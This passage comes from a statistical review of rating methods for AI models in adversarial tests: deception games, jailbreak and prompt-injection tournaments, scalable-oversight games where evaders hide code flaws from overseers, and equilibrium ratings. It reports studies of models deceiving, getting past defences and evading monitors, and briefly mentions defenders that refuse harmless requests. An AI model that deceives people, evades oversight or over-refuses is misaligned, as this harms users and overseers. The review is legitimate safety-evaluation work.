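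Ratings are supposed to correct for this by giving more credit for beating strong opponents, but the size of the correction depends on the assumption of additivity. Deception Elo adds another assumption by treating the crewmates' average rating as a single opponent. One excellent detector and four poor ones then count the same as five mediocre players, even though one convincing accusation might decide the vote.

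Even against good detectors, a deceiver may not need to lie much to win. When He and colleagues replayed Werewolf games without discussion, the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. Discussion therefore matters a great deal, but much of its benefit comes from honest players sharing information. Without it, the seer, a villager who can learn other players' roles, could not tell the others who the werewolves were.

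Milkowski and Weninger found that deceptive players mostly used vague statements instead of outright lies, and that deception was not reliably linked to winning. The second result fits Mirakhor's finding that impostors' ratings in Among Us hardly reflect how well they reduce suspicion.

### Comparing models with people

If every player is a model, a deception rating can't show how the models compare with people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) raised this objection to an earlier Werewolf benchmark, and it applies equally to Deception Elo. A model could lead the ranking because it lies exceptionally well or because the other models are gullible. He et al. also describe comparison with people as an open question.

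Kao and colleagues tried to compare how well language models and people deceive in Mafia, a game with nearly the same rules as Werewolf. They generated 35 games in which GPT-4o played all ten roles, and took 28 human games from an earlier dataset. GPT-4-Turbo then read the transcripts without the players' roles and guessed which two players were the mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues concluded that language models deceive better than people do.

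The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, but these aren't independent, because they are the same 63 games cut off after different days. Even if they were independent, the difference of about six percentage points would have a standard error of about seven. The human games also had slightly fewer players, so random guesses would have succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 38% for the model games. The abstract describes the result as consistent across game days, but on the fourth day the detector did better on the models (78% against 62.5%), though with only nine model transcripts and eight human ones.

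The transcripts also differed greatly in length, averaging about 29,500 words for a model game and about 430 for a human game. Kao and colleagues argue that length didn't overwhelm the detector, because its accuracy improved as it saw more days of play. They may be right, but the models wrote 110 words at a time and the people wrote six, which gives a reader very different clues.

The results of this design also still depend on the opponent, because it replaces a pool of detectors with a single one. GPT-4-Turbo might catch human liars more easily than it catches GPT-4o, while human readers might catch GPT-4o more easily. Comparing people and models on one scale would require putting both in the same games, as deceivers and as detectors. Kao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that mixed them, but object that it made players speak in turn, which may have helped the models.

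### What could reconcile the results

The two main findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because they involve gaps of different sizes between models. In the social games, overall ratings ran from 922 to 1122, but the median gap between neighbouring models was only about 12 points, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B were tied at 1019. A shift of 8 points could therefore reorder several neighbours while leaving the general ranking almost unchanged. Among the card-playing finalists, nearly all the comparisons were between agents of similar strength, so small effects of the opponent pool can change their order.

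The pools also differed in how the models were trained. He and colleagues used general-purpose models that they had not trained for the games. Ananda Kumar's 20 finalists had each trained on between 250,000 and 1.25 million games against particular opponents, which gave them many chances to learn habits that work only against players like those. Results may therefore depend more on the opponent in a pool of specialised models than in a pool of general-purpose ones. Instructions alone can specialise a model to some extent. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write a strategy guide after ten games against itself. With the guide, its werewolves won 67% of games against the unassisted model, up from 37%.

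The type of game matters too, but these experiments can't separate its effect from that of training. Averaging over 18 games may hide opponent dependence that would appear in a single game. Exploding Kittens involves so much luck that even differences in skill produce win rates close to 50%, so the ranking of similar agents can easily change. Hidden-role games may also behave differently. In the Werewolf data of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, for instance, cycles disappeared as the number of games grew.

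Only the card tournament had enough games per pair to measure small effects. A 95% interval around a 55% win rate excludes 50% only after about 385 games. The board games had three matches per pair, and most of the social games had six. A tournament of ten models with 400 games per pair in a single hidden-role game would take 18,000 games, about four times as many as He and colleagues ran. They paid about $170 for access to commercial models and ran the open models on their own hardware. At a similar cost per game, the larger tournament would cost less than $1,000, though leading models would cost more.

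## Attackers rated against defenders

In the tournaments described so far, any model could meet any other. An attack test splits the competitors into two groups. Attackers meet only defenders, so the win-rate table is a rectangle, with attackers along one side and defenders along the other, and each side's scores depend on who is in the other group. The Bradley-Terry model still works, with one set of scores per side:

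$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ stops } j)}{1-P(i \text{ stops } j)} = d_i - a_j$$

where $d_i$ is defender $i$'s score and $a_j$ is attacker $j$'s. Additivity now means that the gap between two defenders, in log-odds, is the same whichever attacker they face. A table of seven defenders and four attackers has 28 entries. Ten numbers are enough to determine the scores, and the other 18 describe departures from additivity.

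One defender can hold up better than another against some attackers and worse against the rest. Which of the two ranks higher then depends on the mix of attackers. Rock-paper-scissors cycles can't form, because attackers never play each other.

When every attacker meets every defender equally often, the fitted scores rank defenders by the average share of attacks they stop. Adding a defender doesn't change the others' averages, so it can't change their order, although a new competitor could in a single-pool tournament. Adding an attacker can change the order because each defender's average then includes its results against that attacker.

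### More than 600 pairings

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) has the largest published table of this kind, covering more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models that had extra training to stop them from refusing to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers tested each pair with up to four published attack methods and kept the best result.

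An attacker's average success rate across targets rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's ability approached the strongest attacker's, and quickly once it passed that level. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their test scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that these models had unusually heavy safety training, and mention that the Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests too.

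For each target, the researchers then fitted a curve to the attackers' success rates:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success}) = k_t\,[\operatorname{logit}(m_a) - \operatorname{logit}(m_t)] + b_t$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the log-odds of $p$, and $m_a$ and $m_t$ are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions. The intercept $b_t$ is the log-odds of success for an attacker that matches the target's ability, and the slope $k_t$ determines how fast success rises as attackers improve.

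Additivity would require every target to have the same slope. The published slopes run from 0.92 for o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Some of that spread is estimation error, since each slope is estimated from about two dozen results. But any two curves whose true slopes differ will cross somewhere, and if they cross within the range of real attackers, the order of the two targets reverses there.

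### The same targets under two attacker pools

The published slopes, intercepts and test scores are enough to calculate the curves' predictions for two small pools of attackers. The weak pool below consists of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, which score 0.19 to 0.21 on MMLU-Pro as attackers. The strong pool consists of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which score 0.59 to 0.62. Rank 1 is the most resistant of the six targets.

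| Target | Success of weak pool | Success of strong pool | Rank, weak pool | Rank, strong pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 32% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 78% | 2 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 74% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 25% | 93% | 4 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 81% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 39% | 89% | 6 | 5 |

Qwen-2.5-72B looks about as safe as Llama-3.2-3B against weak attackers, but it does 12 percentage points worse against strong ones and drops to last. Among all 22 open targets, 25 of the 231 pairs (about one in nine) switch order between weak and strong attackers, while the most resistant models stay near the top.

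These figures come from fitted curves rather than observed results, so some of the reversals may be artefacts of the fit. With 50 requests per pair, an observed success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and several of the gaps are smaller than that. Weak attackers also fail partly because they sometimes don't produce a usable prompt, and the researchers counted those attempts as failures.

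The targets' ranking changes much less between the weak and strong attacker pools than their resistance rates do. Five of the six targets resist most requests from the weak pool but few from the strong one.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* describes a contest for which Amazon chose ten university teams, five to build attackers and five to build defenders. The defenders were coding assistants, and an attack succeeded if it got the assistant to produce malicious code or explain in detail how to carry out a cyberattack. All five defending teams started from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

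*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that competed in the second of three tournaments. It held 200 conversations with each of five defenders and succeeded in 15.5%, 23.5%, 30%, 47.5% and 66% of them. The standard error on each figure is at most 3.5 points, so the spread reflects real differences between the defenders. The attacker averaged 36.5% overall, but it would have averaged 19.5% against only the two toughest defenders and about 57% against only the two weakest.

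The results also clearly depart from additivity, because two of the attacker's several strategies fared very differently against the same two defenders.

| | Success against Defender 2 | Success against Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy | 22% of 32 conversations | 17% of 42 conversations |
| Another strategy | 16% of 74 conversations | 63% of 127 conversations |

A pool that used only the first strategy would rate the two defenders about equal, with Defender 3 slightly ahead. A pool that used only the second would put Defender 2 far ahead. The difference between the two comparisons is more than three times its standard error. (The attacker chose its strategies according to what had worked earlier, which may bias the individual rates a little but hardly explains a gap this large.)

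Because the attackers chose their attacks adaptively, each defender faced a different mix of attacks under the same attacker's name. Even a complete table of attackers against defenders therefore doesn't give every defender the same test. This is reasonable for measuring worst-case safety, since a real attacker would also concentrate on what works, but it makes the cause of a difference between two defenders harder to find.

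Over the three tournaments, the team's overall success rate rose from 27.83% to 34.93%, then fell to 12.29%. The attacker had gained new strategies, so it probably hadn't become weaker. Horal and colleagues attribute the fall partly to tougher defenders. Without an anchor opponent among the defenders, nobody can separate the attacker's progress from theirs.

The organisers ranked teams on more than success rates. The ACTION Institute, which reported on one of the teams, quotes Amazon's announcement that the metrics "balanced security, diversity of attack, and functional code generation". Amazon identified malicious replies with a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, and with expert human annotators. The choice of judge affected scores considerably. In the first tournament, the Lisbon team's score from the static tool was 10.8%, well under half its final figure.

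SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the assessment also covered over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. A defender that refuses everything would stop every attack. Horal and colleagues found that the defenders often refused harmless prompts. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year promised to rank defending teams on the usefulness of their coding systems as well as security. It would also score attacking teams partly on the usefulness of the applications their simulated harmless users built.

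Another contest, the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, changed its rules to widen the pool of attacks. Its entrants are automated systems that find and repair software flaws. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw itself before its repair could count, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, the final tested each repair against the proofs submitted by all the teams. A repair's score then depended much less on its team's skill at finding flaws.

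### The model behind the defence

In Shen and colleagues' attack rounds, a defence program protects a separate target model, so a third competitor affects the result. They tested one attacker against two kinds of defence, each backed by a large or a small language model, for thirty rounds per combination. The attack success rates on two of the four targets were as follows.

| Defence | Backing model | Target 2 | Target 4 |
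|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage classifier | large | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Three-stage classifier | small | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Minimal filter | large | 0.000 | 0.633 |
| Minimal filter | small | 0.000 | 0.700 |

The same attacker and the same minimal filter thus gave 0.000 on one target and 0.700 on the other. On Target 2, the only successful attack in 120 rounds was against the more elaborate defence with the larger model, which makes the worst defence look marginally better than the best. On Target 4 the two kinds of defence are far apart. Target 4 was Ministral 3B, a small model, and Target 2 was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The platform didn't record which models it used, so the researchers worked it out afterwards from request logs, with less certainty for Target 2.)

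The attacker builds up a memory of what has worked. Shen and colleagues ran Target 1 with the attacker in a different state from the one it had for the other three targets, so comparing Target 1 with the others also means comparing different attackers. The comparison between Targets 2 and 4 doesn't have this problem.

Most of the figures come from single runs, and three runs of one combination on Target 1 gave 0.200, 0.000 and 0.200. Random variation of that size can't explain the difference between 0.700 and 0.000, but it makes a single zero weak evidence of safety. Zero successes in thirty rounds is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 12%.

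Shen and colleagues conclude that defences can't be compared using results against different targets. They also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds that the defence itself blocked or filtered.

### A rating for each role

Oversight games, like hidden-role games, need a separate rating for each role. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to maintain oversight and the other tries to thwart it. They recorded how often each model won as overseer against each model as evader, then used the usual Elo formula to fit two ratings for every model, one for each role.

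As with Deception Elo and Detection Elo, a gap between a model's attacker and defender ratings may only reflect rules that favour one side, so the ratings are useful for comparing models in the same role.

Engels and colleagues then compared the role ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. In Mafia, both role ratings rose with general ability, but the detection rating rose faster. In Among Us, by contrast, reasoning models often looked better at deceiving than at detecting. In a debate game, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' stayed flat. In a game about hidden flaws in computer code, the evaders' ratings rose faster than the overseers'.

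The researchers found that stronger evaders won more because they more often produced code that met the game's technical requirements. When code met those requirements, overseers were no more likely to miss the flaw if a stronger model had written it. An evader's rating can therefore rise without any improvement in concealment, much as Deception Elo can rise through efficient play.

### Forecasts for gaps that nobody has played

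Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks an even stronger one, and the chain succeeds only if every check does. For a final model 400 general rating points above the first overseer, with the best number of steps, they estimated a success rate of 9.4% in a war game, 10.0% for hidden code flaws, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. A debate judge who guesses is right half the time, which makes the 51.7% less encouraging.

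The researchers calculated these percentages from formulas, not from matches between the models in such a chain. They assume that each model lies on the fitted line for its role and that the lines continue upward without levelling off. They also assume additivity, which means that a given rating gap corresponds to the same chance of winning whichever two models are involved.

The forecast for even a single check depends on additivity. An overseer rated 200 points below an evader should win 24% of games. Under additivity, another 200 points doubles the log-odds against the overseer, which lowers the forecast to 9%. But in the data of Panfilov and colleagues, the slopes for individual targets ranged from about 0.66 to 1.65 times the median. If the effect of a rating gap varied as much between overseers, the actual win rate at 400 points could be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Such errors could multiply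 over a chain of several checks.

Panfilov and colleagues forecast how often human attackers will succeed against future models. They assume the human scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, although the strongest attacker they tested scored 0.62, and they apply a single line meant to represent the typical target. The line predicts an 11% success rate against a future model scoring 0.95. For the same gap between attacker and target, the individual target curves that the line summarises predict rates from 8% to 78%.

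The line also conflicts with 22 of those 23 curves, which predict more than its 31% success rate for a human and a model of equal ability. The data give good support to the forecast's general direction, that a fixed attacker does worse as targets improve, but not to its percentages.

### What a weak attacker pool hides

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenders against four attackers of increasing general ability. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. The table shows the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the defender resisted everything the attacker tried in its first 150 queries.

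| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

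The defenders rank in almost the same order whichever attacker they face. Gemini 3.7 Flash resists the two weaker attackers more often than 3.8 Flash does and the two stronger ones less often, but the gaps are only three to five points. Noise could easily produce gaps that small, since the resistance rate for one pairing is 11% in one of the study's tables and 17% in another.

The results are also close to additive. Replacing the weakest attacker with the strongest lowered the log-odds of resisting by 1.8 to 2.2 for five of the six defenders below Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3 was the exception, and its result is based on a change from nine scenarios to five. But all four attackers were Gemini models running the same search system, so this pool had little of the variety that produced the crossover in the Nova tournament.

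Resistance can fall sharply against stronger attackers even when the order of the defenders stays the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and 31% against the strongest. Raising the strongest attacker's limit from 150 to 320 queries lowered resistance further, from 87% to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 31% to 6% for 3.7 Flash.

An evaluator with only the three weaker attackers would have seen Gemini 4 Argon resist in all 300 trials, with no sign that a better attacker would succeed. Assuming additivity doesn't give a precise forecast for a stronger attacker, because a defender that never loses has no finite rating. No failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.6%. If the strongest attacker lowers the log-odds of resisting by about 2, as it did for most other defenders, the forecast resistance rate against it is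 anywhere from 78% to nearly 100%.

Checking that the attackers work would not have exposed the problem either. Shen and colleagues include a deliberately weak defence to rule out a broken attacker as the reason for a score of zero against other defences. The three weaker Gemini attackers would have passed such a check easily, since each beat Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in more than 90% of scenarios.

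## Ratings computed from game-theoretic equilibria

In the prompt-injection tests, three weaker attackers made one defender look perfect, and adding more attackers like them would have brought its average resistance close to 100%. An equilibrium rating uses a game to choose which opponents count, instead of averaging over all of them. Two imaginary players each pick a model from the pool, possibly at random, and the win-rate table determines how well one pick does against the other. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own pick. Each model's rating is its average result against the models that the players pick at equilibrium. A weak model that neither player would pick does not affect the ratings, however many copies of it take part.

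### Nash averaging

The simplest version is the Nash averaging of Balduzzi and colleagues, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts by converting every win rate to log-odds, so that $M_{ij}$ is the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$. It then looks for weights $p_j$ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,p_j \le 0 \quad \text{for every competitor } i$$

The weights describe a mixture of opponents that no competitor in the pool can beat on average. The left-hand side is competitor $i$'s rating, which is at most zero and is exactly zero for every competitor with a positive weight.

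In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90% of the time, which is 2.2 in log-odds. The equilibrium gives each competitor a weight of one third. A's rating is 2.2/3 for its wins over B minus 2.2/3 for its losses to C, which is zero, and B and C also get zero. If a clone of C joins, the two copies split C's weight and get one sixth each. A's losses to them subtract 2 × 2.2/6, the same 2.2/3 as before, so its rating stays at zero and all four competitors tie. Under Elo, adding the same clone put B 144 points above A.

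In the table without a cycle, A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, so both players always pick A. The ratings then depend only on results against A.

| | Win rate against A | Equilibrium rating (Elo points) | Fitted Elo (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 |
| B | 45% | −35 | 51 |
| C | 40% | −70 | −166 |

A ranks first, as it should if the top model is meant to be the one that beats the others. But C is now only 35 points behind B, even though B beats C 90% of the time. The gap between two models' equilibrium ratings doesn't predict how they would do against each other.

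The method also gives a consistent result in the poker example, where removing Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed the order of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 beat all three, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on GPT-5.2. Both o3 and Opus won 42% of their matches against GPT-5.2, so they tie at 56 points below it, with or without Sonnet.

### When there are several equilibria

A game can have more than one equilibrium. In the clone example, the two copies of C can split their third of the weight in any proportion without changing the ratings. Ties between different competitors can change them. Suppose A and B each win half their matches against the other, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Any mixture of A and B is then an equilibrium. C's rating is −70 if all the weight is on A, −382 if it is all on B, and in between for a mixture.

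Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, and prove that there is always exactly one such equilibrium. In this example, that equilibrium gives A and B half the weight each, which puts C at −226.

This tie is a counterexample to their theorem that adding exact copies of a competitor never changes the ratings. If B enters twice, the most even (highest-entropy) equilibrium gives A and each copy of B a third of the weight, and C's rating drops to −278. Their proof shows that the old weights, with B's share split between its copies, still form an equilibrium, but not that this equilibrium has the highest entropy. The theorem holds whenever the original equilibrium is unique. Exact ties would be rare with unlimited data, but two equally good models that play 20 matches finish 10–10 about 18% of the time.

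### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had the same idea decades earlier. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) equates Nash averaging with the maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras described in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. The rule gives each candidate a probability of being elected. As *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains, a lottery is maximal if voters prefer no other lottery to it. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head gets a probability of one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states that maximal lotteries are the equilibrium strategies of the game whose payoffs are the majority margins.

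Using margins instead of log-odds can change the weights. In a cycle of three, each competitor's weight is proportional to how lopsided the match between the other two is. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, C gets 73% of the weight with log-odds and 67% with margins. A competitor that beats all the others gets all the weight either way.

The link to voting lets evaluators use theorems about voting. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists several relevant to rating AI agents. One is that copies of an agent don't distort the probabilities of unrelated agents. Another is that a lottery that is maximal for each of two groups of raters is also maximal for the combined group. So if two laboratories' tables give the same lottery, pooling their results shouldn't change it.

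### α-Rank

Nash averaging works for two players whose interests are directly opposed, but Werewolf has many more players. *α-Rank* (2019) describes a method for games with any number of players, based on a model of evolution. For a single pool of competitors, the model starts with a population in which everyone uses the same competitor. Occasionally, one member tries a different competitor, which either dies out or takes over. A competitor's rating is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

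In the formula given by Rowland and colleagues, the chance of a particular switch at each step is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-\alpha m\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the switch improves the payoff, $m$ is the population size, $\alpha$ is the strength of selection and $\eta$ divides the chance equally among the possible switches. When $\alpha$ is very large, a switch that improves the payoff succeeds whenever someone tries it, and one that lowers the payoff almost never does.

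Rock, paper and scissors each get 0.33. In the table without a cycle, the population moves to A and stays there, so A is rated 1 and B and C tie at 0. With strong selection, only which side wins more often matters, so a 51% win rate has the same effect as a 90% one.

Clones also change α-Rank's results. In the 90% cycle with a second copy of C, two competitors now beat A, so the population leaves A twice as quickly. The long-run shares become 20% for A, 40% for B and 20% for each copy of C. This puts B above A, as Elo did. Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank gives a unique answer for games with many players.

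In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (Bailey, 2025), language-model agents discussed difficult policy questions, and a judge compared their answers in pairs. Bailey reported α-Rank alongside Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry. Agents that could revise their own instructions after reflecting on a discussion scored higher on all three measures than those that couldn't. The choice of rating method matters less when one group is clearly stronger.

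### Kings, rebels and prompts

On a chatbot leaderboard, the prompt also affects which model wins, so Liu and colleagues defined a game with three players: a king and a rebel, who each choose a model, and a third player who chooses the prompt. The king gains when the judge prefers its model's answer, and the rebel gains when the judge prefers the other one. The prompt player gains when the judge strongly prefers either answer, so it favours prompts that separate the two models. If it tried to make every model fail, the ratings would depend only on the prompts that models find hardest. The rebel gets the worst possible payoff if it picks the same model as the king, which prevents both from settling on one favourite. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched to that model while the other two players kept their equilibrium strategies.

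With three players, different equilibria can give different ratings. For 17 models and 500 prompts, the researchers found 80 equilibria in which no player randomizes and 128 with randomization, and each of the 128 gave different ratings. To choose one, they start with players who choose almost at random, then gradually make them more sensitive to payoffs and follow the equilibrium as it changes. The result depends on the starting point, which duplicate options can shift. For example, a player with one copy of option A and nine of option B who chooses uniformly at random will choose B 90% of the time.

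To correct this, they replace ordinary entropy with "affinity entropy", which takes into account how similar the options are. With exact clones and the setting used in the experiments, it simplifies to

$$H = 1-\sum_c w_c^2$$

where $w_c$ is the total weight on each group of clones. It is highest when every group has the same weight, however many copies the group contains. In the tie described earlier, it would give half the weight to A and half to the two copies of B together, so C would stay at −226.

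Under this method, the top model kept its rank in the repeated-prompt experiment on public leaderboards. The researchers also compared how a player following each of the 128 equilibria would fare if the other players followed a different one. The equilibrium their method had selected was the least risky. That is a reasonable argument for choosing it, but a different criterion could produce a different ranking from the same votes.

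### Deviation ratings

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, and avoid having to choose a single equilibrium. The concept can be explained with a referee who draws a combination of choices, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. Before the draw, each player can either agree to follow it or commit to a fixed choice. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing.

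A competitor's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who commits to it:

$$r(a') = \mathbb{E}\big[G(a',\text{ others}) - G(\text{line-up drawn})\big]$$

At equilibrium, this change is never above zero. The method first finds the distribution that minimises the largest of these changes. It then fixes the ratings that have reached that limit and repeats the process for the rest. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Several distributions may be equally good, but they all give the same ratings.

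Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings always exist and are unique, for any number of players. Adding an exact copy of a competitor, or a random mixture of existing ones, does not change the ratings. A competitor that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating than the other. In the tie example, C's deviation rating is −382, its result against B alone, whether B enters once or twice.

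The researchers also applied the method to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, by letting two players choose models and a third choose the task. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place because each was strong on a different task. The researchers see this as a fair summary when no model is best at everything. A buyer who mostly needs one of those tasks would learn more from the separate task scores.

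### Small errors can move all the weight

If A's measured win rate against B in the table without a cycle were 49% instead of 55%, B would beat both of the others, and the equilibrium would put all its weight on B.

| | Rating if A beats B 55% | Rating if A beats B 49% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −7 |
| B | −35 | 0 |
| C | −70 | −382 |

C loses 312 points because of an error in a match it didn't play in. In the Elo fit, the same error changes the gap between any two ratings by at most about 31 points.

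Errors of this size are common in small tournaments, because distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% with 95% confidence takes about 385 games. If A's true win rate against B is 55%, B will still come out ahead about 25% of the time after 20 games, 13% after 100 and 2% after 400.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can change abruptly, but prove that the payoff can't. If every log-odds figure in the measured table is within some margin of the truth, no competitor can beat the chosen mixture by more than that margin. In the example, wrongly choosing B means choosing a model that loses to A only 55% of the time. This guarantee is reassuring when picking a strong model, but it doesn't help in judging how good C is.

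Rowland and colleagues studied how noise affects α-Rank. When selection is strong, the number of games needed for a correct ranking grows with the inverse square of the smallest payoff difference, so halving that difference quadruples the number of games. In simulations based on results from a football game and a simple form of poker, reasonably accurate rankings took on the order of 1,000 games per line-up, even with weaker selection. The researchers also showed how to convert confidence intervals for the payoffs into intervals for the rankings. Publishing these intervals would at least warn readers when the weight could easily change.

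Another approach is to build uncertainty into the equilibrium itself. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) looks for the lottery with the best worst-case result over a set of plausible tables. Suppose A's win rate against B could be anywhere from 49% to 55%. Computed from margins, the robust lottery puts five sixths of its weight on A and one sixth on B, instead of putting all of it on whichever model appears to be ahead.

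### A few opponents decide every rating

When one model beats all the others, Nash averaging uses only the results against that model. In the four-model poker table, o3's rating depends on its 200 episodes against GPT-5.2, which gives it a standard error of about 25 Elo points. A Bradley-Terry fit also uses indirect evidence from the other pairs, which lowers the standard error of the gap between the two models to about 17 points. With ten models of similar strength, the standard error would be about 11 points for Bradley-Terry but still 25 for Nash averaging.

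Liu and colleagues found the same concentration among prompts. The small subset that best separates the leading models heavily influenced the ratings. If the judge made systematic mistakes on that subset, adding hundreds of ordinary prompts would do little to correct the ratings.

Players that tie for first in an equilibrium rating aren't necessarily equally good overall. Every player with a positive weight in the equilibrium ties for first by construction, and a player can earn that weight by doing unusually well on a few tasks that are hard for the others. Balduzzi and colleagues re-analysed scores for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari video games. The human tied with the best programs, which they took to suggest that no program had yet surpassed people. However, the tie could reflect unusually good results on a few games rather than equal performance overall.

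The researchers list this loss of control as a limitation, since an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with the weights. An evaluator can partly address this by publishing the weights next to the ratings, so that readers know when a rating measures performance against, say, GPT-5.2 alone.

### Near-copies and the cost of a full table

The theorems about clones cover exact copies, but developers release models that are only similar. Small differences often change the ratings only slightly. Suppose the second copy of C in the 90% cycle also beats the first copy 51% of the time. The second copy then takes C's entire third of the weight, the first copy drops about two points below the others, and A and B stay at zero. Liu and colleagues tested near-copies of prompts by adding small random changes to the payoffs. Even with 1,000 such prompts, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually,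 though they had no proof that this always happens.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves a guarantee for what it calls weak clones, competitors that never do better than the original against any opponent. If a weak clone is removed and its weight is moved to the original, the resulting lottery is still the best robust choice for the remaining pool. An older version of a model might qualify, but a single better result against any opponent would rule it out. In the poker table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 against GPT-5.2 and lost to Opus, but it did two percentage points better against o3, so it isn't a weak clone of Opus.

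These methods also need a result for every combination of competitors, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit can estimate missing ones by assuming additivity. For 17 models and 500 prompts, Liu and colleagues collected eight judgments on each pair of answers, or 544,000 in all. They say that their method can handle tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts on ordinary hardware, but that scaling beyond this would be hard.

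Games with many players are much harder to rate this way. *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that α-Rank has to consider every joint choice by all the players. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's Among Us tournament, 18 models could fill seven seats, which gives about 612 million line-ups. Treating seats in the same role as interchangeable reduces this to 4.5 million, but the researchers ran only 2,054 games. An evaluator could have one model fill all the seats in each role, which leaves 324 line-ups, but the ratings would then not measure how models perform in teams made up of different models.

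Choosing matches adaptively saves some games. Rowland and colleagues stop sampling a comparison once its direction is clear and use the remaining games for comparisons still in doubt. But for a football tournament with ten agents, the stricter versions of their method used all 100,000 games in their budget.

### Equilibrium opponents and real ones

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues argue that rating models against a uniform mix of opponents is unrealistic, because opponents will favour their strongest strategies. This assumption fits a determined attacker who can choose among several tools. It fits less well for a model whose users mostly try simple tricks copied from the internet, since an equilibrium may give those tricks no weight. The equilibrium is also limited to the opponents in the pool, so if the evaluator enters only weak attackers, the equilibrium can only select the best of those.

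In attack tests, the imaginary attacker is also limited by having no information about which defender it will face. This matters because the better strategy can depend on the defender. In the Nova tournament results of Horal and colleagues, one attack strategy succeeded in 22% of conversations with Defender 2 and 17% with Defender 3, while another succeeded in 16% and 63%.

In the game defined by these four rates, one player chooses the strategy and the other chooses the defender. At equilibrium, the defending player picks Defender 2 about 88% of the time, and the attacking player uses the first strategy about 90% of the time. Against that mix of attacks, both defenders fail in about 21% of conversations and get the same rating.

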